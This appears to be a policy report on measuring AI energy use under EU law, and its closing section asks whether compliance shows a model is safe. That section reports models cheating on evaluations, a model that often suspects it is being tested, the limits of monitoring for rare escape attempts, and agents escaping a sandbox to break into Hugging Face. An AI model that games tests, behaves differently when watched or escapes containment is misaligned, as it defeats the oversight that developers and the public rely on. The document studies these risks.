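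Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to estimate energy use from GPU-hours. When Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained this way, some GPUs generated answers while others updated the parameters. Generating answers took about eight times as long as the corresponding update, so the updating GPUs were idle roughly 75% of the time and drew only 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the generating GPUs. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy in this part of training. GPU-hours are therefore no more reliable than FLOP for estimating energy use unless the developer also reports what the GPUs were doing.

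Newkirk and colleagues predicted a server's average power from its FLOP per training step with a typical error of 11.4%, using a curve that rises from idle power and flattens as the load grows. A regulator could use such a curve to check whether a reported figure is plausible if it knew the hardware and how the developer set up the run.

### Google's two figures for one prompt

The usual way to measure inference energy is to divide the energy a service uses over a period by the number of prompts it answers in that time. Google used this method for its Gemini assistant. To find the total energy, it identified every model behind the service, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and traced which machines ran them. It then recorded power at the machines' power supplies for at least a day and added overheads.

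The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh by this full count. For comparison, Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrow figure resembling earlier studies, which came to 0.10 Wh:

| Component | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Other processors and memory in the server | Left out | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | Left out | 0.02 Wh |
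| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | Left out | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The full figure of 0.24 Wh is 2.4 times the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, and only part of that gap comes from counting more equipment. Adding the rest of the equipment multiplies the chips' 0.14 Wh by about 1.7. The other factor of 1.4 arises because the narrow count uses only the most efficient 10% of data centres, to imitate a benchmark on well-used machines. Attributing the whole gap to missing equipment would overestimate the energy used by servers and cooling.

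Even the full count leaves out the user's phone or computer, the internet connection and the training of the model. How much energy training adds to each prompt depends on how much the model is used. Spread over 100 billion prompts, Llama's 35.6 GWh of training energy would add 0.36 Wh to each, more than Google's entire figure. Over a trillion prompts, it would add 0.04 Wh. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for company accounts, no frontier model developer discloses how much use it expects over the model's lifetime.

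Such figures also go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models. The 2024 figure must therefore have been about 8 Wh.

### Per query, per token or per task

Energy per query is easy to understand, but queries range from one-line questions to requests to analyse long reports. Energy per token accounts for length. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* favours reporting per million tokens, partly because many companies already track tokens to control their costs. But a per-token figure can make a model that writes far more than it needs to look more efficient than it is.

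Suppose two models attempt the same mathematics problems. The first writes 400 tokens per attempt and uses 1 Wh per thousand tokens. The second reasons at length, writing 4,000 tokens, but uses only 0.5 Wh per thousand. If the first solves 15% of the problems and the second 90%, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Unit | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Per thousand tokens | 1 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
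| Per query | 0.4 Wh | 2 Wh |
| Per solved problem | 2.7 Wh | 2.2 Wh |

The second model uses less energy per token, much more per query and slightly less per solved problem. Energy per completed task comes closest to what a user wants to know, but somebody has to define the task and judge whether the model completed it. That is feasible for mathematics problems with known answers but much harder for summaries or advice. It also raises the same difficulties as performance tests.

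The query is almost meaningless as a unit for measuring the energy use of AI agents, because one instruction can set off dozens of calls to a model as the agent plans, searches and checks its work.

### How the measuring schemes work

AI Energy Score is a public ranking that gives models star ratings for efficiency. Its testers run each model on set tasks using the same type of chip, the H100, and record mainly the chips' energy use. They process one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but wastes capacity. A commercial service handles many requests together, so one read of the model's parameters from memory serves several users. Elsworth and colleagues therefore expect the scheme's figures to be higher than those for real use. The scheme's suggested adjustments, an extra 30% for the rest of the server and a PUE of 1.2, would turn a measured 1 Wh into 1.56 Wh.

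The ML.ENERGY benchmark is designed to approximate a real service by measuring the energy chips use under a steady stream of requests, processed in batches of various sizes. Its results should be closer to a well-run service's energy use, but they depend on the batch size, which buyers of the service seldom know. Journalists who used the benchmark doubled its figures to account for other equipment and cooling, while Google's data imply a factor of 1.7.

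Software Carbon Intensity for AI is a method of calculation and comes with no standard test. It extends an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, and its formula appears in the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026):

SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

E is the energy used, including by machines held in reserve. I is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of local electricity, and M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware. R is the unit of work, such as a token for a language model, an image for an image generator or a workflow for an agent.

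Suppose a service uses 100 kilowatt-hours to process 100 million tokens, and its share of hardware emissions is 5 kilograms. On Germany's grid, at about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, the score is (35 + 5) / 100, or 0.4 kilograms per million tokens. On Sweden's, at about 20 grams, the score is 0.07, more than 80% lower, although the service uses the same amount of electricity. The score suits a company trying to cut emissions, but a regulator concerned about pressure on the power grid would need to see the electricity use, E, separately.

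The method sets separate boundaries for model builders and users. Builders may report emissions per FLOP, per training token or per parameter, but a developer that wastes half its arithmetic looks no worse per FLOP than one that wastes none. The Green Software Foundation acknowledges that hardware makers rarely publish the data needed for M, and that companies calculate their own scores without any required check.

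### Why closed models are hard to test

Energy use is easiest to measure for someone who controls the machines. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard with which staff at the French bank BNP Paribas can run open models on the bank's own servers and record the energy used by every test. The dashboard stores each energy figure with its test, so a reviewer can check which run it came from.

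A customer of a closed model sees only the answer, how long it took and perhaps a token count. The provider knows how large the model is, which chips it runs on, how many other requests shared them and how much capacity stood idle. The customer can infer little of this from the response time, because a slow answer may come from a large model or a busy server.

Researchers can run a comparable open model and assume that the closed one behaves similarly, but the resulting estimate can be far off. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research on open models that found benchmarks can overstate inference energy by 4 to 20 times because they miss the efficiencies of large services. Providers treat many of the relevant details as trade secrets. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but did not explain what the figure covered or how the company had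 measured it. The figure is close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two count the same things.

### 39 models for the German public sector

Public bodies that want to compare models therefore have to rely largely on estimates. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at the state-owned company Bundesdruckerei compared 39 open and closed models from 13 providers for use in German public administration.

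One study gave models summarisation, question-answering and topic-extraction tasks from nine German-language datasets and recorded how many tokens each model generated. The EcoLogits tool then estimated energy use from the token count, the model's total number of parameters and, for mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters. For closed models with undisclosed sizes, the study used the tool's assumptions.

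Estimated energy use per query ranged from 0.647 to 40.6 Wh, with a median of 1.788 Wh. Reasoning models used especially large amounts, and writing summaries took more energy than the other tasks because summaries are longer. Smaller models generally used less energy, though size was not the only factor, and several small models performed competitively.

The median is more than seven times Google's figure for a Gemini prompt. Different models and tasks may explain some of the gap, but the tool also tends to give high values. Elsworth and colleagues note that its estimate for even a short answer of 50 tokens is between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking open models by energy use than for estimating how much each one uses. For closed models even the ranking is doubtful, because a wrong guess about a model's size makes the estimate wrong.

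The findings on disclosure are more reliable because anyone can check them against public documents. Dalerci and colleagues used 21 questions to score what providers had published by spring 2026. They found no figure for training energy for 33 of the 39 models (84.6%), and no method of measurement for 79.5%. Computing resources and energy scored lowest of the seven areas they examined, at 11.5% of the possible marks. Providers that had signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly better overall, and their advantage was in other areas. Some may have given energy figures to the authorities privately, but a public body choosing a model cannot see them.

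### When a typical query misleads

Garland and Heneghan (2026) argue in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* that a university will greatly underestimate its AI electricity use if it multiplies a published per-prompt figure, such as Google's median, by the number of prompts its students and staff send.

Their first reason is that total energy use equals the number of requests multiplied by the mean, which can be much higher than the median when a few requests use a lot of energy. They simulated how much energy six kinds of request, from ordinary chat to deep problem-solving, would use on large commercial services. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh. Ordinary chat averaged 0.26 Wh and deep problem-solving 5.5 Wh, and the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for 58% of the energy. An estimate based on the median would put 100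 requests at about 30 Wh, but the expected total is about 80 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google chose the median because they wanted a figure that unusual prompts would not distort, and it describes a typical prompt better than the mean does. But Google's version hides even more of the variation than a median over individual prompts would, because it ranks models by their average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If a small model answers well over half of all prompts, the energy used by the heaviest prompts on the larger models could double without changing the published figure.

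The second reason is that people see only some of the requests they cause. When a tool searches documents or acts as an agent, one message triggers several model calls, often with a lot of extra text to process. In a scenario based on current use, a university with 20,000 students sends about 17.2 million messages a year. Multiplying by the median gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, whereas the simulation, which includes agents and other automated calls, gives 17.3, or 3.4 times as much. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, 64.6 million messages give 19.2 megawatt-hours when multiplied by the median and 287.4 in the simulation, or 15 times as much.

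These totals are very uncertain, ranging from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours for current use and from 41.5 to 830.7 for 2030. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of tasks themselves and based their stand-ins for closed models on published open ones. Their median is close to the figures from Google and OpenAI, which they did not use to set up the simulation, but this does not show that their estimates are right for the rare, heavy requests that produce most of the total. The factor of 15 also assumes that agents spread quickly and that efficiency does not improve. Whatever the exact numbers, the argument against scaling up a median holds whenever a minority of requests use far more energy than the rest.

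One procurement proposal is for providers to disclose how many model calls each kind of request generates and the mean energy of those calls. Anyone publishing an energy figure should also state whether it is a mean or a median, how long the prompts and answers were, which class of model and hardware it covers, and whether it includes the energy used by idle machines and cooling.

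## What do energy rules require, and could they set a limit?

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy their models use, but it does not limit the amount. This duty is disputed because the code of practice that most large developers have signed lets them omit the figure in some circumstances. Data centres face stricter energy rules, but each houses many models at once, and a data centre can be efficient even if a model running in it wastes energy.

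### Four provisions and no ceiling

Annex XI, the Act's list of technical documentation, requires providers to record a model's known or estimated energy use. They record the figure for the authorities and do not have to publish it or share it with companies that build products on the model. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, and these are the models that outsiders can measure most easily.

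Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts specifying how providers must measure and calculate such figures, so that authorities can compare and verify them. In spring 2026, the Commission was still collecting material for a method.

Article 40, on technical standards, requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for work on reducing the energy that high-risk AI systems use over their lifecycle, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. The SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission rushed its request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. Technical standards normally explain how to meet a legal requirement, but the Act contains no efficiency requirement for general-purpose models, so a standard for their efficiency could only describe good practice.

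Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include commitments to reduce environmental impact. A company that ignores them breaks no law.

None of these provisions sets a maximum for the energy used to train or run a model. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have added a duty to reduce energy use. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then removed most of the environmental rules. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* adds that the provisions on energy used at inference were particularly weakened.

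In November 2024, the Commission's Irina Orssich said negotiators had discussed energy but "found it not possible to put it in a legal measurable way" (Euronews, 2024). That was a fair description of measurement at the time, and it helps explain why there is no limit. It explains less well why the duty to report is so loose, since a regulator that wants better measurements can start by requiring companies to make them.

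### The energy fields in the documentation form

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns the Act's short phrase about energy into a form. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form with four fields on energy:

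- the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures
- the method used to calculate it
- the computation used for inference on a benchmark task, in FLOP
- the task and the hardware behind that inference figure, for example generating 100,000 tokens on a stated number of chips.

A provider that has not measured its training energy may estimate it from its computing resources, as the Act allows. The form goes further by letting the provider enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks if it cannot make an estimate because a cloud company or chip maker has not supplied critical information.

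The form's inference fields cover operations, not energy. For a dense model with 405 billion parameters, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOP. If the chips used as little energy per operation as they did in training Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 75 watt-hours. A service that handles only a few requests at a time could use several times as much energy for the same number of FLOP. An authority that relied on the form would therefore know little about the electricity a model consumes in use, which for a popular model is most of the total.

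It is unclear whether the Act requires more than this, because Annex XI refers only to the energy consumption "of the model". The news service MLex reads the duty as covering both training and operations in its summary *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), but the form's drafters evidently chose a narrower requirement.

### Lagodinsky's complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to the "N/A" option within weeks. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 29 July 2025) reported that he considered the exemption a violation of the Act and wanted the Commission to correct it when it assessed whether the code was adequate. The authorities approved the code anyway.

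Lagodinsky also raised the matter directly with the Commission. He suggested amending the code to match the Act and then approving it through an implementing act, a legal instrument that would make the code valid throughout the EU. Approving it this way without amending it first would have given the exemption legal weight.

The Commission replied that its role was only to decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption contradicts binding law and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 30 October 2025).

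Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting, explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. She also requested a first meeting by 20 March.

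Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot overrule the Commission or rewrite the code, so closing the inquiry did not itself remove the exemption.

Lagodinsky has the better case on the substance. A developer that rents chips can usually find the number of chip-hours on its bills, and manufacturers publish the rated power of their chips. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of energy use, though one that is too low, and the developer can use the method field to explain what is missing. A developer could be unable to make an estimate if it bought training as a finished service and never learned which chips the supplier used, but that should be rare among large developers.

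The Commission's defence is plausible as an account of procedure but weaker as a reason to do nothing. Outside experts wrote the code, and the Commission had to approve or reject it. But an authority that can reject a code can also tell its drafters what would make it acceptable. The Commission could also act without changing the code. The form's method fields apply only until a delegated act under Article 53(5) sets a common method, and that act could specify how providers should make estimates when a supplier withholds data.

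The code cannot override the Act, so a provider that enters "N/A" when it could have made an estimate may still be in breach of Annex XI. In practice, though, signatories use the code to show compliance, and an authority that has declared the code adequate would have difficulty punishing a company for following it.

### The consultation and the label

In April 2026, while the Ombudswoman's inquiry was open, the Commission began consulting on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI. The consultation ran until 15 May. As part of a study it had ordered, the Commission sought answers from start-ups and large companies that develop or use general-purpose models, and from their suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*.

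The questions covered training and inference. The Commission asked how easily companies can obtain the data needed to assess energy use, and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the AI Office will publish a summary based on aggregated data, without quoting respondents. The answers about data access are relevant to Lagodinsky's complaint because they should show how often suppliers withhold the information.

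The performance question also matters for the study's other purpose, helping to design an energy and emissions label for AI. A label that showed only watt-hours would favour models that give short, poor answers. To be useful, the label would have to compare models that do similar work about equally well.

The Commission has no legal basis in the AI Act for such a label, as MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports. Article 53(5) covers measurement methods for documentation that goes to the authorities, but it does not let the Commission make companies show the result to customers. A compulsory label would probably need new legislation. A voluntary one would avoid this problem, but developers of inefficient models would have little reason to take part.

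A label could still influence buyers, because energy use varies widely between models. In the Bundesdruckerei comparison, the highest estimate of energy per query was more than 60 times the lowest. The models were not all equally capable, but a public body sending millions of queries could save a lot of energy by using a smaller model for simple work.

Individuals have less influence. In a June 2026 report, a United Nations University institute warned about the growing energy and water use of data centres and advised people on how to change their use of AI. Glismann (2026), in *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet*, reports that some researchers called the report a missed opportunity because it did not press technology companies on their responsibility. The criticism applies to labels too, because chatbot users often cannot see which model handles a question, and the provider decides how long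 the model reasons and which chips it runs on.

### Ratings for data centres

Europe regulates the energy use of data centres separately. Those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must already report their energy and water use to an EU database. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission added to this requirement by publishing the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme is separate from the study on AI energy, although Spencer Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, reported on the consultations for both in the same week of April.

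A data centre's efficiency rating is a poor guide to how much electricity a model inside it uses. Suppose one model needs 30 GWh of computing energy in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1, and another needs 20 GWh in one with a PUE of 1.4. The first uses 33 GWh in total and the second 28 GWh, so the model in the more efficient data centre uses more electricity.

A data centre's PUE can get worse when its models become more efficient. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for computing and 28 for cooling and other overheads has a PUE of 1.28. If more efficient models halve the computing load to 50 megawatts, the overheads might fall only to 16, because some equipment runs regardless of load. Total demand would drop from 128 to 66 megawatts, but the PUE would rise to 1.32.

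This is a problem for the one kind of energy limit that legislators have written into law. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The data centre in the example would meet the 2030 limit before its models improved and exceed it afterwards.

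The German government now wants to loosen these rules. *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reports that its draft would simplify the law and bring it back to what the EU requires, and that environmental groups and the industry disagreed about the draft before a parliamentary hearing in October 2026. In the guest commentary *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Burtscher (2026) accuses the government of giving in to large technology companies just as the AI boom is driving up electricity demand. The industry's request for uniform European rules would be more convincing if the EU had binding targets, but *AI, Climate, and Regulation* finds that EU law sets none for data centres' efficiency or use of renewable energy.

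Data-centre reports could at least help in estimating models' energy use. A developer that rents chips needs the building's PUE and the power its servers draw, which the "N/A" option assumes a supplier may withhold. Publishing figures for each site would fill part of that gap, but the EU keeps them confidential. In May 2026, members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to release them, citing an investigation in which corporate watchdogs said the Commission had copied wording proposed by Microsoft, as Pacheco (2026) reported for Euronews. In September the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*.

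### A cap on training energy

A legislature that wanted to limit the energy use of models themselves could start by capping training energy. Each model would get one figure, but that figure would depend on the system boundary, which determines what equipment is counted. Under a cap of 25 GWh, Llama 3.1 405B would pass if only its chips were counted (21.6 GWh) and fail if servers and cooling were included (35.6 GWh). Such differences do little harm when a provider only has to report its energy use, but a cap would need a fixed boundary, meters, and a rule for how to treat experiments and failed runs.

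A training cap could also increase total energy use. Developers can often train a smaller model for longer to match a larger one, which costs more energy at first but less for every answer. Take two hypothetical models of equal quality:

| | Larger model | Smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 GWh | 30 GWh |
| Each answer | 0.5 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| Total after 10 billion answers | 25 GWh | 33 GWh |
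| Total after 50 billion answers | 45 GWh | 45 GWh |
| Total after a trillion answers | 520 GWh | 330 GWh |

The 25 GWh cap would prohibit the smaller model, even though that model would save 190 GWh over a trillion answers. A cap makes more sense for models that few people will use, but those models don't strain the electricity supply.

The amount of compute an energy cap allows also depends on hardware. At the rate for Llama, including servers and cooling, 25 GWh is enough for about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with chips twice as efficient could perform 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the same cap. The rule would reward efficient equipment, which is partly its purpose, but it would most restrict universities and smaller companies that cannot afford the newest chips. It would also be a poor way to limit capability. Counting operations would work better, since measuring energy adds the uncertainties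 of hardware and cooling to those of compute.

### A cap per task

A cap on energy per answer or per task would cover inference, but tasks differ widely in how much energy they use. In Garland and Heneghan's simulation, deep problem-solving used about 21 times as much energy as ordinary chat. A cap of 1 watt-hour would rule out most deep problem-solving, while a cap of 6 watt-hours would not constrain ordinary chat. The law would need a separate cap for each kind of task, and someone would have to decide which kind a request belongs to.

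Companies could also meet the cap by splitting a task into smaller calls. An agent that makes 40 calls to a model at 0.5 watt-hours each uses 20 watt-hours for a single instruction, but each call stays under 1 watt-hour. Counting the energy for the whole instruction would prevent this, but it would penalise an agent that does a day's work from one instruction compared with a chatbot that needs 50 prompts for the same work.

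Any numerical limit would also go out of date quickly. A cap of 4 watt-hours set in May 2024 would have looked strict, at half of what Google's median prompt then used. A year later, it would have been almost 17 times the median.

### A minimum efficiency

A third option is to require a minimum amount of useful work per unit of energy, as the EU does for refrigerators and other appliances. This would handle the trade-off between energy and performance more fairly than a cap, because a model that achieves more could use more energy. But general-purpose models, unlike refrigerators, do many jobs, and a model that is more efficient than another at one job can be less efficient at a different one.

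Which of the two models compared earlier is more efficient depends on the difficulty of the questions. On difficult mathematics, the model that gives short answers used 2.7 watt-hours per solved problem and the one that reasons at length used 2.2, so only the reasoning model would pass a legal limit of 2.5. On easy questions that both answer correctly 95% of the time, the short-answer model would use about 0.42 watt-hours per solved problem, a fifth of the reasoning model's 2.1.

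A minimum efficiency could therefore work only for defined tasks, such as transcribing speech or summarising documents of a certain length. It would have the same problems as performance tests, including leaked questions and models tuned to the test. Testing every model on the same chips would make results comparable, but it would ignore gains from running a model on hardware designed for it. These problems are smaller in procurement, where a public body can define its own tasks, test the candidate models and write an energy limit into the contract.

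### Total use and cleaner electricity

Total energy use can rise even as models become more efficient. If energy per prompt falls by a factor of 33 and people send 40 times as many prompts, total use rises by about 21%. Cheaper and better answers encourage people to ask for more, which economists call the rebound effect. In Garland and Heneghan's university scenarios, which assume no efficiency gains, consumption grows almost 17-fold by 2030. If models became four times as efficient, consumption would still roughly quadruple.

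The energy use of AI and data centres already rivals that of most countries, according to Euronews' *Energy use of AI and data centres rivals most countries* (2026), an article on the United Nations report. Only a limit on total electricity use would be certain to stop this growth, and it would need a way to divide the allowance among companies. It would also restrict useful and trivial services alike, unless companies could trade their shares.

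Whether a legislature should limit electricity use depends on its aim. If the concern is climate change, the source of the power matters more than the amount. A training run of 35.6 GWh causes about 12,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide on Germany's grid and about 700 tonnes on Sweden's. An energy limit would treat both runs alike, whereas an emissions limit would push developers towards cleaner grids. The EU also caps total emissions from its power stations through its emissions trading system, so some of the emissions avoided by limiting AI there could occur elsewhere under the cap. This would not apply to models trained outside Europe.

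Clean power does not relieve a crowded grid, though. A data centre that buys wind power may leave less of it for homes and factories until someone builds more turbines. People also disagree about what counts as clean. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the EU's sustainability label for data centres.

Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) describes a dispute over binding energy rules. Supporters argue that without them Europe will fuel an unsustainable boom. Opponents argue that the AI Act applies across all sectors and that energy belongs in separate laws, such as those on data centres. Some also fear that energy clauses would slow innovation and burden small providers. Separate laws are reasonable for cooling and power supply, but they leave out choices that only a model's developer makes, such as the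 model's size or how long it reasons by default.

An energy trigger would be easier to write than any of these limits. It could apply to a service's total consumption over a year, so nobody would have to define a task. If the threshold were 100 GWh a year and each prompt took Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours, the trigger would cover services that answer more than about 1.1 billion prompts a day. Services that use more energy per prompt would reach the threshold with fewer prompts. Companies above the threshold would have to publish measured figures, and cloud companies would have to give their customers the data to calculate them.

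The AI Act requires the Commission, by 2 August 2028, to report on progress with standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and assess whether further measures are needed, including binding ones. If providers are still entering "N/A" or using different methods by then, the Commission will have little evidence for setting a limit.

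## Does meeting these obligations show that a model is safe?

Meeting the obligations in these laws does not show that a model is safe. Compute, energy and performance figures are weak evidence of how a model will behave. The duties triggered by crossing a threshold can produce better evidence, but its quality depends on who collects it and on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and it is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to report it.

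### What a safety claim needs

A competent outsider can check the claim that a model "is safe" only if its developer names a hazard and a setting and provides evidence the outsider can examine. For example, a developer might claim that its new model will not break into outside computers while staff test its hacking skills on an isolated network. Evidence could include specialists' attempts to get out of the network, records of the model's behaviour in earlier tests, and a rehearsal of the procedure for stopping the model. Checking this evidence would require access to both the model and the network.

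Evidence that a model is safe in one setting may be worthless in another. A model that behaves well as a chatbot, with filters on its answers and no access to other computers, may be dangerous as an agent that runs programs for days without supervision.

### Testing the figures against the claim

Suppose the model in this example took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and 180 GWh to train. Neither figure changes if the developer switches off the model's safety filters or leaves a security gap in the test network, so neither helps an evaluator judge whether the model will break out. An authority can use the compute figure to decide which developer to question. The energy figure could support a claim about a different hazard, such as strain on the local grid.

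A performance score is more relevant, especially a low one, because a model that cannot find flaws in software even with good tools and many attempts is unlikely to break into a computer system. A high score shows that the model could carry out an attack, but does not show whether it would.

Models can also cheat on evaluations. The evaluator METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). One model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A score obtained by cheating overstates the model's skill, but if someone notices the cheating, it is also evidence about the model's behaviour.

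### The case for indirect assurance

A threshold can still contribute to safety through the duties it triggers. Developers of models above it have to look for dangers, protect their models against theft and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they have much of the technical expertise. The law gives public bodies powers to check what the companies say, and is also meant to generate evidence for later policy.

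These duties can reinforce one another. An incident may reveal that an earlier evaluation missed something, and an employee may know that a company is not following its published safety plan. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, most frontier AI frameworks protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

More capable models tend to be better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, according to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). A high capability score is therefore not simply a sign of danger. However, according to the same essay, alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes, and models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

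| Duty | Evidence it can produce | How the evidence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What the model did under test conditions | The tests differ from real use, or the model recognises them |
| Incident reports | Failures that actually happened | The law defines incidents narrowly, or nobody detects them |
| Security | How well the developer protects the model from thieves | The protection may not stop the model itself from getting out |
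| Published safety framework | What the developer has promised to do | The promises may be weak |
| Outside scrutiny | A second opinion on all of these | The developer limits access or publication |

### Independent evaluators

Under SB 53, large developers send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law sets no standard for how thorough those assessments must be. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly, as LawAI points out in its recommendations for amending the law.

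An outside evaluator is less likely to avoid awkward questions, but needs access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR's first results show why such access is useful. In November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating, which outsiders could hardly have established from published documents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

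OpenAI followed in mid-November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline to make one.

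### When a model suspects a test

Even an evaluator with full access may see only the model's best behaviour if the model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

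To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, the failure rate that the evaluator sees is

0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

In 1,000 tests, the evaluator would see about two failures. In real use, where the model might rarely suspect that it is being tested, it would fail about 50 of every 1,000 tasks.

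The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. But evaluators cannot tell from good results alone whether a model generally behaves well or does so only when it suspects someone is watching. They can make tests more realistic or compare results with records of ordinary use, though a capable model may also suspect a test when there is none.

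The number of tests matters too. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, that limit is one failure in 1,000 tasks. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a month could then see up to 1,000 failures a month, even if the tests matched real use perfectly.

Developers can also monitor models at work, for instance by having software read their written reasoning for signs of trouble. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, quotes a researcher named Küsters, who warns that finding such signs after one known incident is much easier than raising the alarm in time. Timely detection is hard because real trouble is rare. Suppose agents perform ten million tasks and try to escape in ten of them. A monitor that catches nine of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1%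 of the harmless tasks would raise about 10,000 alerts, so staff would have to investigate roughly 1,100 alerts for each real attempt they found.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had also confined the models to a network without internet access. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test and without anyone telling them to.

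LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and some 700 of them joined the attack. They performed more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

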